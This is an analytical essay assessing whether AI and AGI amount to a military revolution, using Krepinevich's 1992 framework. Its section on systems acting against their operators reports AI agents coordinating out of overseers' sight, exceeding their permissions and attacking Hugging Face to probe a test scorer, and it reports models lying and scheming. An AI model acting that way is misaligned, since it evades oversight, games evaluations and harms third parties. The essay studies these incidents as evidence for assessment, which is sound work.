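Krepinevich warned that layering new systems on old doctrine only makes a force somewhat better at what it already does. Much recent military writing on AI proposes such layering. For example, *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) proposes using AI to condense the reports that go up to commanders and the guidance that comes back down. This could be very useful, but it would support an existing method, mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them.

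Small Wars Journal has published a more radical idea for a war between two militaries equipped with AGI. People would still decide whether to start the war, but if the enemy attacked first, the systems would respond without waiting for permission, because the side that slowed down to let humans intervene would lose. This takes the Soviet argument about shrinking warning time to its limit. Nobody can test the idea without an AGI, and the article says it may sound like science fiction. Some Chinese strategists want to use AI to dominate an adversary's psychology and perception of information, an idea Daniels found intriguing. None of these proposals has been tested the way the German army tested its armored divisions before 1940.

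Organization has changed least. In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a report for CSIS, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) criticize American headquarters for still using a staff system about 200 years old. They consider it too slow for AI agents and propose three models for smaller staffs, called networked, relational and adaptive. Their criticism suggests that the core structure of command had not changed by mid-2025. War on the Rocks (2025) published an argument against reorganizing around AI yet, on the grounds that the American defense establishment regularly convinces itself that a revolution is under way.

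The history of electricity suggests what real organizational change would look like. In 1899 Congress merged the Navy's engineers with its line officers, so that every naval officer had to be an engineer in some sense. Britain formed a corps of electrical and mechanical engineers in 1942, and by May 1945 it had 158,000 people. An assessor of AI should look for similar changes in who gets promoted or which permanent units exist, and give little weight to pilot offices and new job titles.

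### Does AI only improve existing ways of fighting?

Daniels concludes in a longer paper, *The "AI RMA"*, that in the near term AI may be more likely to complete the reconnaissance-strike revolution than to start a new one. If he is right, AI is the last stage of the change that ONA described in 1992. Faster processing of sensor data and better-guided drones fit this view well.

Burdette et al., in a RAND study, expect larger changes. They conclude that the American military should use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience, and might have to change important aspects of how it operates. Their argument for mass uses Lanchester's square law, a First World War model of combat that assumes each side's losses at any moment are proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. A force's strength is then its effectiveness per aircraft multiplied by the square of the number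 of aircraft.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives RAND's example of 300 excellent autonomous jets against 950 simpler drones. Each jet is nine times as effective as a drone:

- Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win because having three times as many aircraft offsets a ninefold advantage in quality. RAND took the nine-to-one ratio from the German Me 262 jet and the American P-51 of 1945, and thinks it is about the largest quality advantage anyone could expect against a capable enemy. A manned Chinese J-20 might cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. Three robotic fighters would then cost about two-thirds as much as one J-20, so the side with more aircraft could also have spent less.

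The result depends heavily on the assumption that every drone can find and fire at a target all the time. If only a third could at any moment, their total would fall to about 300,000 and the jets would win easily. The model also leaves out skill, which Biddle considers decisive. It supports buying more cheap aircraft but can't show how many would be enough.

On deception, RAND argues that AI could help hiders as much as finders. Software could direct decoys, generate false radio traffic and time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. RAND adds that combining reports from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means no known method solves every case quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a commander needs only a good enough answer, which approximate methods often provide. RAND argues more convincingly that even a superintelligent system can't analyze information its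 sensors never collected. This limit also counts against the "information dominance" Krepinevich expected.

RAND expects mission command to survive for a similar reason. Forward units and headquarters would each still know things the other doesn't, however well AI helps both to think. In cyberspace, RAND expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run by writing software with fewer flaws, although the AI tools would themselves become targets.

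Most of what RAND describes is therefore a shift within existing contests. It would become a revolution in Krepinevich's sense only if forces reorganized around cheap mass and deception and became dramatically more effective. Daniels's view describes well what armed forces have done with AI so far, but it is less reliable as a forecast. The French army of 1940 had also used tanks, aircraft and radios to improve its existing way of fighting. An assessor would see the same early pattern whether or not a new technology was going to transform warfare.

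### Effects through the whole economy

Tanks mattered mainly to armies, but almost any organization can use AI. *Engines of Power*, by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, explains why this should make AI's military effects slow and broad. Economists call electricity, the steam engine and the computer general-purpose technologies. Such a technology keeps improving, has many different uses in many industries, and brings its full benefits only after people change other technologies to fit it. People use screws everywhere, but screws don't qualify because their only use is to fasten things.

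Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to affect military power in three ways. It produces many separate improvements, in areas such as communications and logistics as well as weapons. It also makes industry more productive, which lets a country make more and better equipment. Its largest effects take decades to appear, because armed forces need new skills and organizations to use it.

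Their main evidence is the history of electricity. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 and took about fifteen years to integrate it, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

Ding and Dafoe also argue that a military can't exploit such a technology without a strong civilian industry. Before the First World War, the Russian military paid for electrical research, trained scientists and developed relatively advanced electric mines, but Russia had no leading electrical companies. In 1914 its army at Tannenberg had so little equipment and knowledge of encryption that the Germans could read its marching orders. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which required a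 narrower set of skills, so general backwardness does not fully explain its weakness in electrical technology.

The theory predicts that AI's largest military effects will take decades to arrive. The current wave of AI began with deep learning in the early 2010s, so if it follows electricity's timetable, those effects might not come until around the 2050s. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) likewise think that AI may take longer to affect national power than some enthusiasts claim, because the effect depends on applying AI to thousands of different tasks.

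OpenAI makes the related argument that general-purpose advances have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of its examples is the marine chronometer, which was invented for trade but let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. According to SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), Jason Pruet was the lead author and OpenAI's chief economist was a co-author. OpenAI benefits from this argument because it sells a general-purpose technology, but Ding and Dafoe had published theirs five years earlier.

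The date is the weakest part of the theory. It rests on one case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, and they cite evidence that the wait has become shorter with each new general-purpose technology. AGI could also remove some causes of delay. People had to train electricians and invent machines that used electricity, but an AGI could do much of the equivalent work itself. It would have more trouble overcoming resistance from officers who feared losing authority, so organizational delays would probably outlast technical ones.

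The theory is more useful as a warning about where to look. ONA was watching for a new blitzkrieg, a single way of fighting that anyone would recognize once it had won a campaign. AI could instead improve maintenance, intelligence work and arms production a little each year, and these gains together could decide a war without a new way of fighting. An assessor would need to track how much each country's factories can produce and at what cost, which the four-part definition leaves out.

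### When the parts advance together

In Krepinevich's account, the parts of the precision revolution arrived one after another over about forty years. He wrote that operational concepts had seldom come before the technology they needed. This slow sequence gave an office like ONA time to see the next stage coming. AGI could eliminate that time by speeding up AI research and devising operational concepts itself.

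The labs report that the first of these has begun. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings.

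OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. But *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help.

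These are large changes in how the labs work, but they don't show how much faster the research goes. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with the rest, or lower, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, does not show a sustained doubling of the pace. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch puts the best model's gain at 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists that model at 167, a gain of about 16 points a year. The pace did nearly double in April 2024, but Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code then. The pace has been steady since, and an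 assessor can't tell from the index alone whether AI contributes little to research or contributes a lot while research gets harder.

AI could also propose thousands of operational concepts and test them in simulations, which is close to what Krepinevich hoped computers would do. But the simulations would be only as reliable as their assumptions about the enemy. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* includes the argument that a military AGI would have blind spots that a motivated opponent could find and exploit. Its main example is the fall of France. The German plan depended on a successful deception and on enormous risks. Nobody could have known beforehand whether those risks were wise, and greater intelligence might not have helped.

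Even with AGI, field exercises and promotions would still take months or years, so the technology and the written concepts may advance together and leave tested concepts and organizations far behind. A single answer such as "the early 1920s" would then mislead a minister. An assessor should date each part separately and report how fast the gap is growing.

### Systems that act against their operators

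In his definition, Krepinevich assumes that people decide how to use the new systems. He expected more automation, but only to carry out human plans faster. Events in 2026 showed that this assumption can be wrong.

In July, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scorer worked. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack or organized the agents to carry it out.

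Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not find out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A four-day gap could be very dangerous between two hostile states, because a government might sincerely deny an attack that its own systems had carried out.

Tests suggest that more capable models may do this more often. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that an early version of Astra attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute ran the tests in simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but the difference between the two models is still worrying.

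These problems go beyond ordinary unreliability, so it is not enough to rate the system as a worse weapon. A faulty missile may miss, but it does not choose a new target and look for a way to reach it, as an AI system might. Foreign Policy (2026) adds that general-purpose AI systems are vulnerable to hacking and have lied to and schemed against their users. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists AI systems alongside states and terrorists as threats to national security.

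Calling current models a separate adversary probably claims too much. According to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to understand a test and had no political aim. But an assessor could add control as a fifth part of the definition, and measure how often systems exceed their instructions and how long their operators take to notice. The assessor would then no longer overrate a force whose AI was powerful but poorly controlled.

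### RAND's five problems

RAND's list of what AGI could do to national security is a useful check on the 1992 framework. Mitre (2025) presented the list to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*.

| Problem | Example | Would the 1992 framework have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A first cyber strike that overwhelms an enemy's defenses | Yes; ONA was looking for one-sided advantages like Germany's in 1940 |
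| Systemic shifts in power | A new balance between hiders and finders, or between precision and mass | Partly; it covers the military balance but not economic growth |
| Nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction | A "malicious mentor" that explains each step to an amateur | Mostly not; its main threats were states |
| Artificial entities with agency | An AI that escapes its operators and acts across computer networks | No; it assumed that people control their weapons |
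| Instability | A race for AGI that triggers a war | Partly; it covered pressure to strike first with weapons in the field, but not a race to build them |

The framework works best for wonder weapons, which may be the least pressing of the five problems. In a talk that June, summarized in SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre said that no such tool yet existed. In Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. He is more concerned that it could put weapons of mass destruction in many more hands and undermine social cohesion. Zweibelson, by contrast, thinks AGI would exceed even nuclear weapons, but he too expects it to attack social cohesion. Krepinevich's definition concerns how armed forces fight, so it does not obviously cover that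 kind of harm.

Experts also disagree about how the speed of AGI development affects stability. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so faster development could make the world more stable. Miles Brundage argues that fast development leads companies to cut corners and makes catastrophic accidents more likely. The 1992 framework can't resolve this disagreement because it starts with what forces can do rather than what rivals fear the other side is about to build.

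Mitre opened his testimony with a case that shows the framework's main weakness. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, all as good as the top 1% of humans. Under Krepinevich's definition, this would be only a technological change, because no armed force would yet have a new concept or organization. But it could upset the balance between cyber attack and defense before any force had time to adapt. An office should therefore brief the minister on such a model at once, even if it judges that no revolution has happened yet. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) similarly advise governments to prepare for disruptive events this decade whether or not they expect much from AI.

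Mitre also warned that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. For example, releasing a powerful cyber model widely would help defenders find their own flaws and reduce any single state's advantage, but it would also give amateurs the same tool.

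## Working out who will take part and where the technology comes from

Marshall's fourth question was who else would take part over the next twenty years. Krepinevich was better at judging which states could compete than which would. He expected many of the key technologies to come first from commercial companies, but said little about how the government would find out what those companies had built, which may be the hardest part of assessing AGI.

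### Three categories of competitor

Krepinevich sorted potential competitors mainly by their people, money and technology.

| Category | Members in 1992 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| I: could compete at once | Germany and Japan; possibly Russia, and France with an ally; the European Union as a bloc | None built a comparable force in the next twenty years |
| II: could begin competing in about ten years | China, India, Israel, Britain, France and Russia; perhaps Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Ukraine | China became the main competitor; Ukraine built strong drone forces after Russia invaded it; Brazil and South Africa stayed out |
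| III: could only look for countermeasures | No list, but North Vietnam and Iran as past examples | Iran was still fighting this way in 2026 |

The top of the ranking was a poor guide to events. Germany and Japan had the industry, but neither tried to build a long-range strike network on the American scale, and as late as 2013 Watts found that no other power had one. Japan decided to buy long-range missiles for striking enemy territory only in December 2022, in response to China and North Korea. China, meanwhile, had destroyed a satellite in 2007 and developed a missile for use against aircraft carriers. Krepinevich's ten-year estimate for China was somewhat too early, but he did list it. He put France and Russia in both of the first two categories, so it is hard to say whether he was right about either.

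He counted "political will" as a barrier to entry, alongside technology and a large economy. His conclusions, like Marshall's memo, set the allies aside because they had little motive to compete. The conclusions therefore gave a better forecast than the categories alone. He also proposed a list of warning signs that a state was about to compete, but didn't draw one up.

The 1992 categories leave out whether a country wants to compete, and a rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an analyst in 1992 had given Japan a 95% chance of being able to compete and a 10% chance of wanting to, and had given China 50% and 80%. On capacity alone, Japan would have looked almost twice as likely to compete as China. Multiplying the two chances gives Japan about a 10% chance of competing and China 40%.

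Krepinevich also drew up the categories as if every competitor would have to match the United States. He pointed out elsewhere that regional powers could settle for much less, such as keeping American forces out of nearby seas and airspace. China set out to do roughly this, which required far less than a global network of satellites and bombers. He would have ranked China higher if he had asked how much each state needed for its own purposes.

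Krepinevich suggested that the United States discourage friendly states from competing by guaranteeing their security, or by lending them satellites and drones in a conflict. The United States kept its alliances with Germany and Japan, so they may have stayed out of the competition partly because the policy worked. That makes the assessment harder to score on who would take part.

ONA corrected the picture fairly soon. In the late 1990s it supported Michael Pillsbury's studies of Chinese military writing, which gave it a source more like the one it had once had in the Soviet theorists. Its 1999 summer study on Asia in 2025 treated China as a likely source of trouble whether it became strong or stayed weak. That forecast was hard to refute because it covered both outcomes, but it directed attention to the right country. By then analysts close to ONA were naming China and India first among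 possible challengers and treating Germany and Japan mainly as allies to keep.

For AGI, the list of participants has to include companies. Their motive is fairly easy to establish, because the labs say what they are trying to build and spend accordingly. States are harder to judge, because many can rent a foreign model instead of building their own, as long as they trust the supplier. That trust may have weakened in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer. The department lifted the order after 18 days, but the episode reportedly renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American technology. Krepinevich had wanted to lend systems to friendly countries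 so that they would have less reason to build their own, and the export order probably had the opposite effect.

### What the 1992 text expected from commercial firms

It is easy to assume that ONA was thinking only of technology that armed forces had paid for, since Assault Breaker and the Gulf War dominate the story. But Krepinevich wrote that advanced technologies would increasingly appear first in the commercial sector, and he gave three reasons:

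- Many of the technologies behind the revolution had started there.
- The end of the Cold War had weakened international controls on military technology and on technology with both civilian and military uses.
- Military research was shrinking relative to commercial research, and he saw no sign that this would change.

The last reason is the strongest, and it applies much more strongly to AI. The point about export controls is more about why technology would spread than where it would originate, and it has become much less convincing, as Anthropic's foreign customers found out in June.

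Krepinevich also expected the Pentagon to need priority access to commercial satellites, similar to its existing arrangement to call on civilian airliners in an emergency. He asked whether it could practice using that access in peacetime so that it would work in a war. He worried that depending on foreign suppliers for essential parts could give them a "technological veto" over American operations. He compared this to the Suez crisis of 1956, when American pressure forced Britain to abandon a military operation.

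He was thinking of foreign suppliers and of an ally that disapproved of a war. In 2026 the Pentagon had a similar dispute with a supplier in San Francisco.

### Who integrates AI for the US military

Krepinevich expected some capabilities to stay mainly in the defense sector. These included data fusion (combining reports from many sensors into one picture) and battle management (using that picture to direct forces). The most important was integration, the skill of connecting many systems and networks so that they work together. He thought an advantage based on a single technology would probably not last, because rivals could buy or copy it. Integration would be much harder to copy because it also depends on training, organization and experienced people.

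He considered whether the United States should avoid making its systems too easy to use, so that rivals with fewer skilled people would struggle to operate copies. He decided this might not matter much, since the real difficulty was connecting the systems.

The point about a single technology seems to hold for AI so far. By May 1, 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified networks, according to the Congressional Research Service. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the terms allowed "lawful operational use". With eight suppliers, the Pentagon is less exposed if one falls behind or withdraws.

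Integration has partly stayed with defense specialists, as Krepinevich expected. Palantir, a software company that sells heavily to the government, supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps officers choose targets. Anduril, a newer weapons company, sells software that links sensors and drones. But much of the software these companies build belongs to them rather than to the Pentagon. General models from the frontier labs are also moving into the same work. The reported military uses of Claude include operational planning, which is close to battle management.

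AI could erode this advantage further, because much of integration is writing software that lets incompatible systems exchange data, and models are best at writing software. A rival with a good model could then connect its own systems with far fewer experienced engineers. But a model can't provide access to secret data, or replace the years of exercises in which units learn to trust the integrated systems. The engineering part of the advantage will therefore probably shrink faster than the organizational part.

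An assessor could measure whether the lab or the integrator holds the advantage by replacing one lab's model with another's in a working military system and timing how long it takes to restore the same performance. The advantage lies with the integrator if this takes a week and with the lab if it takes a year. In February 2026 President Trump gave departments such as Defense six months to phase out Claude, which suggests he did not expect a quick swap, though he may have allowed extra time for contracts and paperwork.

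### What an assessor can see

ONA had a good view of the American side from inside the Pentagon. Krepinevich could also draw on the Russians' published theory and a growing number of conversations with them. He knew less about other opponents. The Gulf War had shown the Americans how little they knew about Iraq's Scud missiles and nuclear facilities.

A frontier lab is on the assessor's own side, but in some respects an assessor knows it more as ONA knew an opponent.

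| What the assessor needs to know | ONA on American weapons, 1992 | Government assessor on an American lab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exists | Program and budget records within the department | Published reports on released models, and early access to some others if the lab agrees |
| How well it works | Weapons tests, exercises and a recent war | The lab's own tests, plus limited government testing |
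| What is coming next | The officials running the programs | Announcements, and whatever the lab's staff choose to share |
| What has gone wrong | Military reports on failures | Company disclosures, outside evaluators and lawsuits |

The published reports are mostly system cards, in which a lab describes a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards. They can be long and frank, but the lab decides what to test and what to publish. A lab usually publishes the card when it releases the model, and its own staff may have been using the model for months by then.

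Government testing is meant to fill this gap. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which major developers let a Commerce Department center test models before release, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order to build on this work. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers may give the government access to a model for 30 days before deploying it. Ropes & Gray (2026) adds that the National Security Agency will run classified benchmarks.

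Thirty days is enough for a useful test, since METR needs only a week or two. But the test comes at the end of development, and models can do harm before then, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The scheme is also hard for outsiders to judge. The White House finished the details in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that they were still unpublished.

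The Commerce Department center is also very small. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published in November 2026, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the center to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could soften its findings, while others think the connection could bring it more money and attention. ONA also reported directly to a senior official, but that official had to use its work, and its director stayed for over forty years.

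Outside evaluators may now see more of OpenAI than the government does. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, also from November, describes agreements under which four organizations will work inside the company. Depending on the study, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo Research will look for models that could secretly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training.

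This is much better access than a system card gives. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and the terms, and the evaluators mostly study safety rather than what a model would do for an army. OpenAI says the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (MercoPress, September 2026) reported that Trump and the companies signed it on September 29. Because the accord is voluntary, a company can leave when it becomes inconvenient, and an assessor would most want the information at that point.

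In a lawsuit, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. No court has tested the claim yet. If it is even roughly right, an assessor who relied on the well-known incidents would have badly underestimated how often such incidents happen.

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a new Pentagon assessment of emerging technologies that will also recommend how to keep America's military advantage. According to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026), Elon Musk, the Anduril founder Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich lead the project under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Musk's xAI supplies AI for the classified networks, and Anduril sells weapons and software to the military. Both men know the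 technology well, but they would profit from some conclusions more than others.

Three watchdog groups have sued over the project's secrecy and membership, and on November 23 a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reports her view that the government had asked for trust without offering verification. The contractor running the project says participants gain no advantage in later purchases. Even so, the assessor would lose the independent view that made the Soviet theorists so useful to ONA. Some expertise is also moving the other way, as Jim Baker, who ran ONA after Marshall, has gone to Anthropic.

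### Spending

The companies' spending explains much of their independence. The four planned to spend $725 billion in 2026 on data centers and other long-lived assets (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That is about five times the Pentagon's regular budget for research, development and testing, which was roughly $140 billion to $150 billion a year in the mid-2020s. A senior senator quoted by Defense Daily expected the entire defense budget for fiscal 2027 to end up closer to $1 trillion.

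These totals measure different things. Most of the companies' money buys buildings and chips, and some of those serve ordinary cloud customers. Microsoft and Amazon also rent computers to labs that they don't control. The Pentagon's figure covers everything from submarines to vaccines. The comparison mainly shows that the government could not build a rival to the labs with its existing research budget, even if it stopped developing weapons.

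The figures for a single lab may be more useful to someone negotiating for access. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million. In May 2026 the company's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the whole contract was worth less than half a percent of a year's revenue at that rate. Anthropic was taking in as much as the government testing center's yearly budget about every two hours. Unlike Assault Breaker's contractors, a frontier lab can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

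### The break between Anthropic and the government

Until early 2026 Anthropic was one of the labs the Pentagon knew best. The company said in June 2024 that it was the first to put frontier models on classified government networks. In written answers to Congress after a June 2025 hearing, it said that collaboration had been "key" to the government's understanding of what models could do in national security (Anthropic 2025). Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because people learn a lot about a tool by using it.

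In January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted reports that the forces had used Claude and that Anthropic had then asked the Pentagon about the use of its models. Negotiations over the terms of use broke down that winter.

The two sides describe the disagreement differently. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons, because it did not think current models were reliable enough for them, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of their rights. Axios reported that Hegseth told Congress that Anthropic's head "shouldn't have a sole decision-making over what we do".

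Michael describes the restrictions as much broader. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reposts an account of his November 20 television interview, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that because the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, a tool they can't use for that work puts the supply chain at risk. Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic's standard terms were stricter than the two exceptions it insisted on in the talks, but nobody can check this without seeing the drafts.

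The break then went through several stages:

1. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.
2. On March 3 Hegseth issued formal decisions under two different laws. Anthropic sued in California and Washington six days later.
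3. In late August the California judge struck down one of the designations. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation".
4. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

The appeals court found the Pentagon's concern about reliability reasonable. The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The majority held that the law did not require the supplier to have hostile intentions, while the dissenting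 judge thought it did. The California ruling concerned a law that does require a bad motive, so the two decisions don't directly contradict each other.

Part of the government's case is weaker. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The judges relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates, which is true of almost any software supplier. The law firm adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

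Anthropic's supporters object mainly to how the government acted. Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider, and MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* summarizes their brief. The officials point out that Hegseth announced the decision four days before he formally made it, and argue that he supplied the reasons afterward. They also warn that the ruling could make the government lose access to advanced AI and discourage labs from building in safeguards.

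The designation was still in force in late November 2026. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

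The government still had some contact with Anthropic's models. The Pentagon reportedly kept using them in the Iran war after the talks failed. In May Michael called Mythos, the company's cyber model, "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. By November he said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply chain work. Other agencies may still learn about the newest models directly, but an assessor in the Pentagon, who most needs to know their military value, would have to rely more on others' reports.

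The dispute may also make other labs less candid about what their models won't do or can't do well. Anthropic's statement that its models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons was valuable evidence, since companies seldom argue against selling their own product. The company did benefit in one way, since Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after the ban. But the government then used Anthropic's objection to a possible operation, and the model's refusals, as evidence against the company in court, which gives other labs a reason to say less.

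The Pentagon can argue that it has plenty of models to study because eight other companies have accepted its terms. Those suppliers help it keep its systems running, but they help an assessor less, because the excluded lab might make the next large advance. Governments could reduce this risk by negotiating access for assessment separately from contracts for use, and giving that access to an office that does no purchasing. A dispute over autonomous weapons would then not determine whether the government knows what a new model can do.

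## Getting institutions to act on an assessment

An assessor can judge a change correctly and still have no effect, because other people control the budgets and promotions. ONA could advise the Secretary of Defense but could not give the services an order. Within a few years of the 1992 assessment, the services had adopted its vocabulary but kept buying most of the weapons ONA expected to decline. Some real changes followed, but showing that the assessment caused them is much harder.

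### The four issues

Marshall sent Krepinevich's assessment to Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, with a memo marked "information", which meant Cheney did not have to decide anything. Marshall urged him to read the last four pages, which raised four issues for senior officials.

One question was how to find the right innovations. Krepinevich distinguished between using new technology to carry out the same operations better and using it for a more effective kind of operation. Past revolutions had created formations such as the carrier battle group and ended others, such as the horse cavalry. He wanted to know which formations would appear this time and which would disappear, and how the Pentagon could widen its search over the next two or three years. Marshall later suggested war games set in the future, field exercises and experimental units.

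Getting armed forces to adopt an innovation was a separate problem. The British writers J.F.C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart described the ideas behind blitzkrieg, but the Germans reorganized their army around them. In the United States in the 1920s, innovation happened within the individual services, without an overall plan and often to meet a particular need, such as seizing bases across the western Pacific. Service leaders drew talented young officers into the new branches by giving them a path to the highest ranks. Krepinevich thought innovation would be harder in the 1990s because many of the new methods would involve more than one service. He suggested a larger role for the Joint Staff and the regional commanders, who were less tied to any one service.

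Krepinevich worried about the Pentagon's usual practice of specifying what a weapon must do before buying it, which makes little sense while ways of fighting are still changing. He wanted the armed forces to be able to buy moderate numbers of new systems, try them and change their minds. He feared that smaller budgets would instead push officials to try to get the requirements exactly right. Secret programs and the Skunk Works, Lockheed's fast-moving design group, showed that other methods sometimes worked, but Krepinevich wrote that "we are not at all certain what should be done".

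The last issue was whether the United States should develop the new capabilities with its allies or try to keep a lead over everyone. It could want allies to be as capable as itself, or have them rely on it for some services. Krepinevich thought the answer might depend on the kind of mission.

He had several reasons to offer questions instead of a program. ONA's job was to diagnose, and this was a first study, with suggestions he called very tentative. He also argued that innovation on this scale would take decades, so officials needed to keep experimentation going rather than simply carry out a list of reforms. He and Marshall also thought there was time.

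These are good reasons to raise questions, but readers can also welcome questions without acting on them. The assessment named tanks, manned aircraft and large ships as likely to lose importance, but it did not recommend that any service cancel anything. A general could agree that warfare was changing without changing his budget. This may explain the favorable reviews that surprised Krepinevich and Marshall.

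### From vocabulary to procurement

During the 1990s ONA spread the idea by paying for workshops and war games in which officers fought simulated wars set decades in the future. The Army War College's April 1994 conference helped make the debate public, and the college published both supporters of the idea and skeptics such as Cooper.

*Joint Vision 2010*, issued in July 1996 by General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, officially adopted much of the idea. It described four concepts for future operations: dominant maneuver, precision engagement, full-dimensional protection and focused logistics. All four relied on information superiority, which is close to what Krepinevich had called information dominance. But the document did not specify what any service should stop buying, and each service could fit its existing programs under one of the four concepts.

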